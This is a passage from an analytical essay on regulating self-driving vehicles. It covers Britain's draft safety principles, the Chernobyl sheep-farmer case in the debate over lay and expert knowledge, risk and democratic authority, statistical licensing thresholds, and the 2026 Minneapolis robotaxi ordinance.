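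Principle 8 requires a vehicle to detect instructions from emergency services and respond to them safely. This covers the problem that San Francisco's firefighters reported, although the consultation paper does not mention them. None of the ten principles deals directly with excessive caution, which rural drivers had raised. Wolmar describes overtaking a test vehicle that was stuck in a single-lane London street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

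### From good behaviour to fewer crashes

In the draft, the Department for Transport infers that if each self-driving vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles as a group will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. It supports this focus on behaviour with the workshops, the work of its own driving-test agency and the Dutch approach.

A vehicle's behaviour can be tested before it goes on sale, but its crash rate is known only afterwards. But passing a test does not guarantee safety. According to figures RoSPA cites, one in five new drivers crashes in their first year, despite having passed a driving test. Drivers in Stirling asked for the benchmark to include "experience", because a 17-year-old may pass the test without having met many of the situations that someone with 30 years of driving has. Vehicles can gain much of that experience in simulation,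 but several respondents to the call for evidence doubted that simulated or structured tests fully reflect real roads.

One workshop participant and one respondent to the call for evidence suggested a numerical target, such as matching the safest few per cent of drivers. The government rejected this mainly because it would have too little data when it has to decide. Road death figures support that view. Great Britain had 1,624 road deaths in 2023 over roughly 330 billion miles of traffic, or about one per 200 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than average. Wolmar reports a couple of dozen test vehicles in London. If 24 of them drove day and night at 25 miles an hour, they would need more than a century to cover that distance.

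That argument is weaker for the years after approval. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a growing fleet would soon produce useful injury figures. The transport secretary must report every year on how the vehicles perform against the Act's two aims, but without an agreed number it will be hard to tell when the vehicles have failed.

### "Equivalent to", not "higher than"

The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the draft uses "equivalent to". The department's main reasons are that a higher standard has no definition, that it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation on self-driving vehicles, and that the extra requirements would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries.

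The lack of a definition is a poor reason, because the department also found no clear definition of "careful and competent". The argument about delay is stronger and resembles RAND's. The consultation paper cites Waymo's American record as evidence that self-driving vehicles can already outperform average drivers, but accepts that other companies may do worse and that results may differ on British roads. The argument from international rules is partly about cost, since a company that meets one shared standard can sell in several countries without repeating its tests. The UN text would set a minimum by requiring safety "at least equivalent" to that of a competent and careful driver.

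The choice also makes the 73% harder to interpret. The workshop researchers concluded that the criteria should define careful and competent as the standard of "the very best drivers", but the draft has no such definition. Under its tenth principle, any comparison should use data from British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and obeying traffic rules, which could describe a large share of people on an ordinary day. Some participants thought the benchmark should mean the top 5% of drivers, while another put half of all drivers in the category. People who supported the benchmark because they pictured an elite driver have not necessarily agreed to the standard in the draft.

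### What the draft leaves out

The draft has no separate principle on explainability (the ability to say why a vehicle behaved as it did) or on resistance to cyberattack. The government thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with both. Of the 61 respondents to this question in the call for evidence, 61% agreed with the government's approach and 26% disagreed. Most of those who disagreed wanted one or both of these principles. Some argued that people cannot trust a vehicle if nobody can explain its behaviour, and RoSPA pointed out that the decisions of some machine-learning systems are hard for anyone to interpret.

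The workshops give mixed support for an explainability principle. Only six of the 84 participants chose explanations as the evidence they would trust most. But rural non-drivers thought that plain accounts of how a vehicle would handle unusual situations were essential to trust, and Leicester non-drivers wanted vehicles to explain their actions to passengers. Explanations also matter after a crash, though participants didn't have to consider this. Investigators who cannot find out why a vehicle failed may be unable to tell whether the rest of the fleet will fail in the same way.

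The government also left out software updates, seat belts, passengers' wellbeing and the sharing of lessons after incidents, arguing that licences and conditions of approval are a better place for them. That is reasonable for seat belts, which have little to do with how a vehicle drives. But independent certification, which participants trusted most, is part of the approval process, and the government had not yet consulted on the details of that process. The public has therefore seen which behaviours officials will look for, but not the full arrangements for checking them.

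### Responses to the draft

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Workshop participants had made the same complaint, and one called the benchmark "quite woolly". Because it came from both an industry body and members of the public with no stake in the industry, ministers cannot easily attribute the complaint to a lack of technical knowledge.

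CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transport specialists, wanted self-driving vehicles to do more than match careful human drivers. It asked for a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries, and for explicit priority for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It also warned that the vehicles could add traffic and draw passengers away from public transport, so it wanted the government to assess safety across the whole road network. The Act's aim of safer roads overall could address this danger, but nearly all of the ten principles concern how a single vehicle drives.

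The government had not announced a final version of the statement by early December 2026. Lightwood expected to put it to Parliament in 2027, and the Department for Transport planned to have the wider rules in place in the second half of that year. The department says developers can meanwhile gather evidence on British roads through trials and driverless pilots, although the test vehicles that Wolmar described in London still had safety drivers. Approval under the national standard will not settle whether a passenger service may run in a particular city. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers that question for the capital.

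## Whether lay claims should carry the same weight as expert claims

San Francisco's firefighters noticed problems that crash rates don't capture, but most Americans misjudge how Waymo's vehicles compare with human drivers. Whether lay people are well placed to make a claim about self-driving vehicles therefore depends on the claim. Some arguments from the sociology of science seem to imply that officials should generally give lay and expert claims equal weight. Much of the debate over this view goes back to a study of sheep farmers in north-west England.

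### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Ministers and scientists first dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas for three weeks. The restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the national flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

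The three-week forecast relied on scientists' knowledge that lambs excrete half their caesium about every 12 days. Lamb from the Cumbrian fells had measured 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, and the legal limit was 1,000. On clean grass, such a lamb would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 after three weeks.

But the grass did not stay clean, because upland soil is acid and peaty, so the plants kept taking up caesium and the lambs kept eating it. The scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as lowland clay does. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and did not lift the last restrictions until June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

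The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers about the crisis, and his paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes how officials ignored what the farmers knew about their own work. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture until caesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer expected it to "be reduced to a desert in days". Government scientists also tested whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would bind the caesium. They spread it on fenced plots and measured the sheep in each one. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

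The two sides also disagreed about where the caesium came from. The area with the longest restrictions was close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing site where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills. Many farmers suspected Sellafield. Scientists said they could tell the sources apart by comparing two forms of caesium that decay at different speeds. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about twice as much of the slow-decaying form as of the fast-decaying one, while older Sellafield material had about ten times as much. The scientists told public meetings that this comparison ruled out Sellafield as the source.

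Scientists had told the public that there was a simple answer to where the caesium came from, but officials later admitted that only about half of it was from Chernobyl. The rest came from older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The ratio of caesium isotopes can in principle reveal a mixture, since equal amounts of Chernobyl and Sellafield caesium would give a figure between three and four.

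| Question | Government scientists | Farmers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would the lambs stay contaminated? | About three weeks | One told Wynne that nobody knew | Some farms stayed under restrictions for 26 years |
| Could the lambs wait on valley grass? | Yes | No, the grass would run out | The farmers were right |
| Would a fenced bentonite trial work? | Yes | No, the sheep would lose condition | The farmers were right |
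| Where did the caesium come from? | Chernobyl | Many blamed Sellafield | About half came from Chernobyl, and some of the rest from the 1957 fire |

In one popular version of the story, *physicist and shepherd*, the farmers predicted years of contamination while the physicists predicted three weeks. Wynne credits the farmers with knowledge of grazing and flocks, not with that prediction. Ecologists told him that they had known how long the caesium would last and had warned the government. If they remembered correctly, the government not only disregarded the farmers but also listened to the wrong scientists.

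A sceptical review in Times Higher Education, *Woolly thinking in the field*, accepts that the scientists made these mistakes but objects that local people in Wynne's and similar studies had great difficulty with the science. A farmer who is right about fences can still be confused about isotopes, so both points can be true.

Relations improved when farmers began to help the monitoring teams and discuss the readings with them. Nisbet reports that farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about uncertainty. The farmers had seen some of that uncertainty themselves. One watched 13 or 14 sheep fail a radiation test and only three fail when the official repeated it. This cooperation worked without anyone treating a farmer's opinion about soil chemistry as equal to a soil scientist's.

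### Three premises for levelling

The argument for levelling cognitive authority has three premises:

1. Lay people know relevant things that experts do not.
2. Credentials do not track that knowledge.
3. There is no neutral standpoint from which to rank lay claims against expert ones.

If all three premises are true, officials seem to have no good reason to prefer an expert's claim to anyone else's. The Cumbrian farmers illustrate the first two, since they understood hill sheep without formal qualifications, while the scientists misjudged peat despite having them. But those two premises show only that officials should listen to some people without credentials on some questions. Justifying equal weight for everyone's claims also requires the third premise.

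The third premise has some support. In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) argue that public facts carry values, starting with the choice of which realities matter. California, for example, collected official statistics on robotaxi collisions but left it to firefighters to report when robotaxis blocked their engines. A regulator who compares the two kinds of evidence as if they had been collected on equal terms is already favouring the companies.

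### Objections to the premises

The first premise is true of particular people and subjects, which makes it a poor basis for trusting the public in general. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, list several cases in which popular opinion was wrong. In one case, users of a battery additive launched in the 1940s lobbied for it after government scientists had found that it had no significant effect, and the head of the testing agency temporarily lost his job because of the campaign. The users had experience of the product, but someone whose battery lasts well after a dose of additive cannot tell how long it would have lasted without one.

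Direct observation can mislead in other ways. In 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask in front of television cameras to show that the flask was safe, and it survived. The board had removed the wheels of the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which might have made the crash worse if left in place. Viewers could not know that this mattered. Similarly, a viral video of a robotaxi shows what the car did, but not what its sensors detected or how often cars do the same thing.

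The second premise is more plausible, and scientists sometimes act on it. When Jacques Benveniste claimed that water could keep a substance's biological effect after dilution had removed the substance, scientists brought in a stage magician, who knew more about trickery than they did. Credentials are also weak evidence of knowledge outside a person's speciality. Still, an engineer who has trained and worked on brakes is more likely to be right about brakes than a person chosen at random. Some people without credentials know a lot, but credentials are still useful when an official knows nothing else about a speaker.

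The third premise conflicts with the best evidence for the first. People can say that the farmers were right about the fenced sheep only because the trial gave a result that both sides could recognise. If no test could rank the two claims, there would be only the farmers' own opinion that they were right. Being unable to rank two claims also would not make them equal, just as being unable to open two sealed boxes is no reason to conclude that they contain the same amount of money.

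Caudill, a law professor, quotes a well-known statement of the opposing view, that whether people believe a claim depends far less on its truth than on who makes it, to whom and from which institution. This may be a good description of how claims come to be accepted, and it explains why officials believed the three-week forecast, but a forecast that allowed for peat would still have been better.

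### Ranking people by experience

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, accept the first two premises and reject the third. They agree that credentialed experts should not settle technical questions alone, but they worry about what they call the problem of extension. Once officials include people without credentials in technical decisions, they need some reason not to include everyone.

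Collins and Evans rank people by relevant experience. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anyone can be an expert. In their view, the sheep farmers were experts without certificates, and belonged to a group as small and specialised as the scientists. They add that experience has to produce a skill other people lack, since a person can have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it.

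They distinguish two useful levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to contribute to the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with those who do the work but can't do it themselves, as may be true of a sociologist who has spent years among physicists. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep, and the scientists had it in radioactivity, but the scientists had too little interactional expertise to learn from the farmers.

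Lay and expert knowledge can be combined even if only one side understands the other's language, and that side is then responsible for combining them. If neither side can do it, a go-between can help. In San Francisco, AIDS activists won a place in discussions of medical trials after learning the language of the research. Similarly, a fire department that wants engineers to change a vehicle's software could appoint an officer to learn how the software works, but it would be fairer to expect the company's engineers to learn how a fire scene works.

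Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate knowledge from rights. In it, London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers gain an owner's rights over the sheep, but all the expertise stays with the farmers.

Collins and Evans class cars as technologies for mass use, whose users acquire a kind of expertise that shapes the design. This makes cars a difficult case for their theory, because it seems to make nearly every road user an expert on self-driving vehicles. That reopens the "problem of extension", the question of how far participation in technical decisions should extend. The solution is to ask what people learn from using the road. Pedestrians learn how drivers signal that they will give way, and drivers learn where a junction is confusing, but neither group learns the injury rate of a robotaxi fleet this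 way.

The theory also has a weak foundation, as its authors partly admit. They cannot give a timeless reason for preferring scientists' judgements about science, and say only that they like the kind of society that does so. A committed defender of the third premise need not share that preference. The practical argument is stronger for officials, who often have to decide before scientists agree. Treating every claim as equal is also a decision, and it would have meant treating the fenced trial's designers and the farmers as equally likely to be right.

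### Choosing the question

Wynne replied in 2003 in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, as did Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. Both object that Collins and Evans start too late, because somebody has to choose a question before anyone can rank the people answering it, and that choice is not a technical matter. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff calls this choice framing and puts it first among four things that policymakers should examine, ahead of who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how society learns.

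In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, Wynne (2008) says that critics have misread him as arguing about how much lay people know. He grants that scientists have the advantage on technical questions within their training. He criticizes institutions for reducing a many-sided issue to a question about risk, then assuming that anyone who still objects must have misunderstood the risk. He thinks officials keep reinventing the deficit model in this way after formally dropping it.

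The question a regulator asks affects who counts as an expert. A robotaxi company's statisticians know most about how many people its fleet injures per million miles, but firefighters know most about what delays a fire engine.

Collins and Evans answered their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), but their original paper already contained a reply. In it, they divide a decision into a political phase, in which everyone affected has rights, and a technical phase, in which expertise counts. They also accept that specialists may have been given questions that do not match the public's concerns. Citizens can therefore help choose the question without being as good as specialists at answering it.

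Wynne doubts that the two phases separate so neatly. Officials often present a finding as pure science when somebody's priorities have already shaped it, and the word "safe" in an announcement about robotaxis can hide a choice about which harms to count. That is a good reason to make officials state the question they asked, but it doesn't support giving lay and expert claims equal cognitive authority, because two people who disagree about which question matters can still agree on who has the better answer to each. The remaining dispute is mostly about social authority.

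### Does an expert need the public's trust?

Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik argued in 2025 that, on matters affecting the public's interests, nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as trustworthy. Watson (2025) summarises their argument and replies to it in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*.

Giubilini and colleagues think that counting how many experts take each side cannot settle a dispute between them, because experts can follow a majority for bad reasons, such as money or reputation. Their example is COVID-19 vaccination for children aged 12 to 15, which the American public health agency recommended but Britain's vaccine committee recommended against because of uncertainty about safety. The researchers want experts to earn authority by being humble, honest and open about uncertainty.

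Watson objects that someone with a better view of a thing is in a better position to describe it, whether or not anybody believes them. If expert authority depended on public trust, people could never be wrong to distrust an expert, because their distrust would remove the authority. He also doubts that openness reliably earns trust. When hackers released climate scientists' emails in 2009, many readers mistook normal scientific conduct for misconduct. In another case he cites, British consumers became less confident in a genetically modified food after hearing that the government was satisfied with its safety.

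Watson is right about cognitive authority. Whether people listen to a source is a separate question from whether they should. The ecologists' warning about caesium deserved belief even though the government ignored it, and Waymo's injury record does not get worse when people distrust the company. Honesty still matters because it affects whether people listen.

His confidence in expert agreement fits self-driving vehicles less well. It relies on long periods of study, criticism and independent review like those germ theory has been through, and robotaxis have not had them. The companies that run robotaxis also own much of the evidence about them. In Cumbria, scientists from several organisations agreed almost completely that Sellafield was not to blame, but they had overstated the evidence.

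Watson suggests that people who cannot judge a claim themselves rely on an expert they already trust in a neighbouring field, and suspend judgement if they have none. Someone who cannot assess Waymo's statistics might ask a road safety researcher or an insurance analyst. Regulators can also consult such experts, but they cannot suspend judgement for long, because leaving an application undecided keeps the vehicles off the road.

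### Four tests for a claim

Collins and Evans describe signs that outsiders can check without understanding the science. These include whether a speaker has suitable experience or a history of unreliable claims, and whether the claim is consistent or suspiciously self-serving. A regulator could turn them into four tests:

- **Relevant experience.** Has this person done or seen the thing that the claim is about?
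- **Feedback.** Has the person found out whether similar judgements in the past were right?
- **Interest.** Would the person gain if others believed the claim?
- **Independent evidence.** Does the claim agree with evidence from a separate source?

Experience without feedback can make people overconfident. Most drivers rate themselves as safer than average, partly because they crash too rarely to learn otherwise. The scientists who made the three-week forecast had plenty of experience with caesium, but they had no results from upland soil showing that it behaved differently there.

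A claim from someone with an interest in the outcome can still be true, but it needs more outside checking. An admission against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight. The test of independent evidence is the most important of the four because it can override the others. The evidence must come from separate sources, since ten engineers who have all read the same company report provide little more evidence than one.

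Watson warns that frauds can imitate track records, credentials and plain speaking, and that these signs become less reliable as the stakes rise. This seriously limits the first three tests, which an outsider often has to judge from what the speaker says. The fourth is harder to fake because a dishonest claimant would have to control someone else's data. A regulator can use the tests to decide roughly how much to rely on a claim while better evidence comes in, but not to establish that the claim is true.

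### A firefighter, a commuter and an engineer

The tests work better on claims than on people, because the same person can be a good source for one claim and a poor source for another. The table applies the tests to two claims each from a firefighter, a commuter who has never ridden in a robotaxi, and an engineer at a robotaxi company.

| Claim | Experience | Feedback | Interest | Independent evidence | Weight |
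|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter: a self-driving vehicle blocked our engine for eight minutes | Direct | Immediate | Small | Dispatch times and the vehicle's recordings | High |
| Firefighter: the vehicles are more aggressive because they are learning | None with the software | None | Small | None | Low |
| Commuter: robotaxis injure more people than human drivers do | None | None | Small | Contradicts Waymo's record and the insurers' check of it | Low |
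| Commuter: robotaxis stop on the crossing by my office most mornings | Direct | Daily | Small | A street camera could confirm it | Fairly high |
| Engineer: our software recognises a fire hose | Direct | Test results | Large | Needs an outside test | High after that test |
| Engineer: we will operate in every large city within two years | Partial | Slow and rare | Large | Earlier forecasts failed | Low |

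The firefighter has a small conflict of interest, because a department in a public dispute with a company has a reason to write up every incident. This matters little for a report of a single blockage, which the vehicle's recording can confirm, but it matters more for a claim about how often blockages happen.

Riding in self-driving vehicles teaches people little about rare crashes, so the commuter's claim about injuries is weak for reasons other than her lack of rides. Her one advantage over the engineer is that she has nothing to sell. If she says she would rather have a human driver, the tests do not apply, because that is a preference, and she knows it better than anyone.

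The engineer has the deepest knowledge of the three, but in a narrower area than the job title suggests. Someone who works on object recognition can explain why a car mistakes a hose for a shadow, but may have no better idea than the commuter whether cities will issue permits.

### Developers' forecasts

For example, expert forecasts of when self-driving vehicles would be common did badly on these tests. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told a journalist that the company would reach complete autonomy in about two years. The next year, Tesla announced hardware that Musk expected to drive a car from Los Angeles to New York without human input by the end of 2017, as Stilgoe recounts in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*. In 2019 Musk told investors, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". All three dates passed,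 and the cars Tesla was selling in 2023 still needed an attentive driver.

Musk had access to his engineers and their data, so he did not lack information. But Tesla was selling an upgrade called "Full Self-Driving", which gave the company an incentive to be optimistic. It also takes two years to find out whether a two-year forecast was right. After the first date passed, he seems to have become no more cautious, because in 2019 he put the goal only one year away.

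*The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* calls Tesla an extreme example, but finds that almost all the companies competing to develop the vehicles told a similar public story, in which the vehicles would soon cope with the world as it is. In its anonymous interviews, developers and other specialists were more cautious. A former employee of one company thought that a naive investor might expect a car to learn driving from data alone, and that the reality was much harder. The same person said that if the wind tilted a traffic light so that it no longer matched the car's stored map, the car could stop.

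These remarks do much better on the tests than the forecasts. The speakers had worked on the technology and were admitting weaknesses that their industry preferred not to advertise. The contrast also fits a pattern that Collins and Evans describe in science, where the people closest to a problem are the slowest to become certain because they keep hearing the counterarguments, while people further away hear a simplified version and become confident sooner.

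Cautious forecasts can also be wrong, as the Swedish developers' partly outdated pessimism shows. The failed forecasts show that company leaders judged timing poorly, not that the technology was impossible. This matters to a transport authority considering cutting a bus route because a company expects to run robotaxis there in two years. The company's engineers may be the best source on what the vehicles can do today but a poor source on when the service will start.

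## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Engineers may know best what a robotaxi can do, but a city still has to decide whether it wants robotaxis on its streets. People disagree about how much social authority experts should have over that decision.

### Why knowledge does not confer a right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not give experts the right to decide for everyone else. His reply to an expert who claims that right is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which.

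His reason is that laws force people to obey, so their authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. If a city gave engineers two votes each on robotaxis, other residents could object that engineers may share a bias, such as a liking for new machines, that does more harm than their knowledge does good. This worry is realistic, since the experts in the Driverless Futures survey were mostly men and unusually keen on technology.

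The main objection to Estlund is that bad decisions kill people. Suppose a city votes 60 to 40 to ban a fleet that has one injury crash per million miles, compared with three for human drivers. If the fleet would have replaced 20 million human-driven miles a year, the ban leads to 40 extra injury crashes a year. Some of the people hurt will have voted against the ban, and others will have been too young to vote. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares ignorant voters to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. The defendant could fairly reject that verdict, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an incompetent majority.

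Estlund can meet part of this objection. In his view, democracy has authority because everyone can accept the procedure and it tends to produce better decisions than choosing at random. An elected government can also hand a decision to experts and take it back if they do badly. The experts' authority then comes from the people who appointed them, as British officials' power to judge vehicles comes from Parliament. The danger of bad decisions is therefore a strong reason to delegate, but it doesn't give experts the right to decide when nobody has given them that power. How much to delegate depends partly on whether public fear of a technology is usually a mistake.

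### Sunstein's case for cost-benefit analysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people often misjudge risk. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. On this account, a widely shared video of one crash can outweigh millions of uneventful miles. He also argues that strong feelings make people neglect probability. For example, in an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

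Fear of one danger can push people towards a worse one. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the next year.

Sunstein wants trained officials to use cost-benefit analysis so that they see the effects a frightened public overlooks. They list the effects of a decision, including the harm from delay, estimate the size of each and convert it into money where they can. For a robotaxi licence, they would weigh fewer injuries and easier travel against slower buses, blocked fire engines and drivers' lost wages. He does not want the total to settle every question, since a government may have good reasons to protect poorer people even at a net cost.

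### The reply from Kahan and Slovic

Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues reviewed the book in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), drawing on a national survey of about 1,800 Americans. People's cultural outlook strongly predicted what they considered dangerous. People who valued individual freedom and a clear social hierarchy worried less about pollution than people who valued equality and solidarity. The reviewers concluded that people's judgements of risk express a view of how society should work. Someone who calls robotaxis dangerous, for instance, may partly mean that a distant company should not control their street. An agency that treats such judgements as errors takes a side in a dispute about values while appearing neutral.

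Sunstein's best answer, given the same year in *Misfearing*, is that a factual belief can reflect someone's values and still be false. If a voter overestimates robotaxi injuries because she dislikes large companies, officials should take her dislike seriously but not base rules on her estimate, because such rules could cause injuries without making companies less powerful.

The strongest counterargument is that cost-benefit analysis contains value judgements. Economists often price an effect by what people would pay for it, and richer people can pay more. Suppose 1,000 well-off passengers would each pay $300 a year to have robotaxis, and 1,000 low-income bus passengers would each pay $100 a year to avoid the delays that robotaxis cause. The analysis would show a net gain of $200,000 a year, even if the delays matter more to the bus passengers than the rides do to the well-off passengers.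 An economist's training doesn't entitle her to decide that this is the right way to weigh the two groups' interests.

Sunstein is more convincing on how many people the vehicles injure, and Kahan and colleagues are more convincing on which effects should count. An official could separate these questions by asking which parts of an objection would remain if the objector accepted the crash figures. Some objections would remain, since Americans who had ridden in self-driving vehicles were as likely as others to want communities to have a say.

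But people don't always accept the figures. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people from different cultural groups disagreed more about the danger of climate change when they were better at science and mathematics. A city therefore can't assume that good information will lead people to agree before it has to decide.

### A licence that statistics cannot settle

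Experts alone could not set the safety threshold, even if the public had no mistaken beliefs. Suppose human drivers in a city have 3 injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has had 3 in 2 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 6. The fleet looks twice as safe, but the difference may be due to chance.

If the fleet is really no safer than human drivers, the number of crashes in 2 million miles will vary around an average of 6. The standard formula for rare, independent events (the Poisson distribution) gives the chance of three or fewer:

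e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2 + 6³/6) = 0.00248 × 61 ≈ 0.15

A fleet no safer than human drivers would do this well about 15% of the time. That differs from the chance that this fleet is no safer, which also depends on what was known beforehand. An expert who had thought the fleet equally likely to be as dangerous as human drivers or half as dangerous would now put the chance that it is as dangerous at about 28%. An expert who had started with more doubt about its safety would reach a higher figure from the same crashes.

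The regulator has to decide how many crashes a fleet can have and still get a licence. A stricter limit makes it less likely that a fleet with no safety benefit is licensed, but more likely that a much safer fleet is refused.

| Rule: license the fleet if it has had, in 2 million miles | Chance of licensing a fleet no safer than human drivers | Chance of refusing a fleet twice as safe |
|---|---|---|
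| At most 1 injury crash | 2% | 80% |
| At most 2 | 6% | 58% |
| At most 3 | 15% | 35% |
| At most 4 | 29% | 18% |

Many scientists accept at most a 5% chance of a false positive. Under that convention, the fleet could have no more than one crash, and a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would fail four times out of five. The convention is suited to journals, where the aim is to avoid publishing false findings, but it was not designed for decisions in which refusal also leads to injuries.

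Whether 15% is low enough depends on how much harm each error does. If the regulator counts only the total number of injuries, 15% is hardly a problem, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers adds no injuries, and a fleet 50% more dangerous would pass the same test only about 2% of the time. A regulator who also counts lost jobs and blocked fire engines would see harm in licensing a fleet with no safety benefit, and might insist on the second row, even with the same statistics.

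The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence we should demand for a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We need more evidence to conclude that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He concluded that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. That division of labour would work for a robotaxi licence, with statisticians publishing the whole table and someone with social authority choosing the row.

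More test driving would make the choice easier. Over 20 million miles, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes, and a fleet twice as safe would have about 30. With a limit of 42 crashes, the chance of approving a fleet only as safe as human drivers would be about one in a hundred, and so would the chance of rejecting one twice as safe. But 100 vehicles running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 11 months to drive that far. If the company could have run 1,000 vehicles in that time, and they were in fact twice as safe, keeping the fleet small would have led to about 270 more injury crashes, assuming that the rides replaced human driving. The people on the test streets also bear the danger if the vehicles turn out to be unsafe.

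Stilgoe and Mladenović call the question of how safe is safe enough "unavoidably political". They point out that since 2000 American roads have become safer for drivers but more dangerous for pedestrians. The table cannot show a shift like this because it counts every injury crash the same.

### Whose voices reached the House of Lords

Parliaments are an obvious place to make such judgements, but the evidence they receive can be one-sided. In autumn 2016 the Science and Technology Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, held an inquiry into self-driving vehicles. In its call for evidence, the committee stated that the government aimed to make the country a world leader and asked whether the government was doing the right things, but not whether the country should have the vehicles.

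The committee received written evidence from 85 authors, including 12 government departments or agencies. Many of the others had government funding for work on the vehicles. Members of the public could write in, but staff also approached likely stakeholders directly. Lord Hennessy, a sceptical member, detected "a slight sound of the tambourine being rattled" and worried that the process attracted evangelists.

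Researchers later classified all 3,350 paragraphs on road vehicles in the inquiry's documents. About 10% addressed whether the vehicles should happen at all. Half of these treated the vehicles as highly desirable and about a third as inevitable. Only 80 paragraphs, 2% of the total, treated their desirability as open to question, and members of the public wrote 16 of those. The documents discussed risks more often than benefits, but mostly as obstacles to introducing the vehicles. Several contributors described the public as bad drivers who did not understand how the technology would benefit them. The head of the government's unit for self-driving vehicles advised treating surveys of public opinion sceptically, since people had not yet properly encountered the technology.

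The committee did listen to some of the doubts. Its report warned about cars that hand control back to a human and urged the government not to forget other ways of reducing casualties. An inquiry into how to carry out a policy will naturally hear from the people carrying it out, but this becomes a problem if ministers later treat the inquiry as evidence that the country wanted the policy.

Mladenović, Stead and colleagues (2020), in *Governance cultures and sociotechnical imaginaries of self-driving vehicle technology*, compared Finnish, British and German policy documents from 2013 to 2019. All three countries assumed that the vehicles should contribute to economic growth. Mladenović and colleagues warn against removing the subject from politics, and they see a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A government can easily steer a technology early on, but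 it doesn't yet know the effects. By the time the effects are clear, steering is slow and expensive. *Steering the Future* (2025), published in *Policy and Society*, examines the place of expert knowledge and stakeholder views in policy reports on the vehicles.

### Minneapolis and the human monitor

Before any robotaxi had carried a paying passenger in Minneapolis, four city councillors proposed requiring a licensed driver in every self-driving vehicle, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). Companies would have had to pay these monitors at least the minimum wage and obtain a city licence. Minnesota had no rules of its own for self-driving vehicles. A state task force had recommended allowing them without drivers under new regulations, but legislators had not passed any.

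The councillors' reasons were safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Councillor Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes to Silicon Valley. Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban and pointed to the benefits for people who cannot drive.

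The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance on driverless vehicles on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey defended his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Frey called the measure a back-door ban and wanted "thoughtful regulation for safety" (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override him, two votes short of the nine it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters promised to try again.

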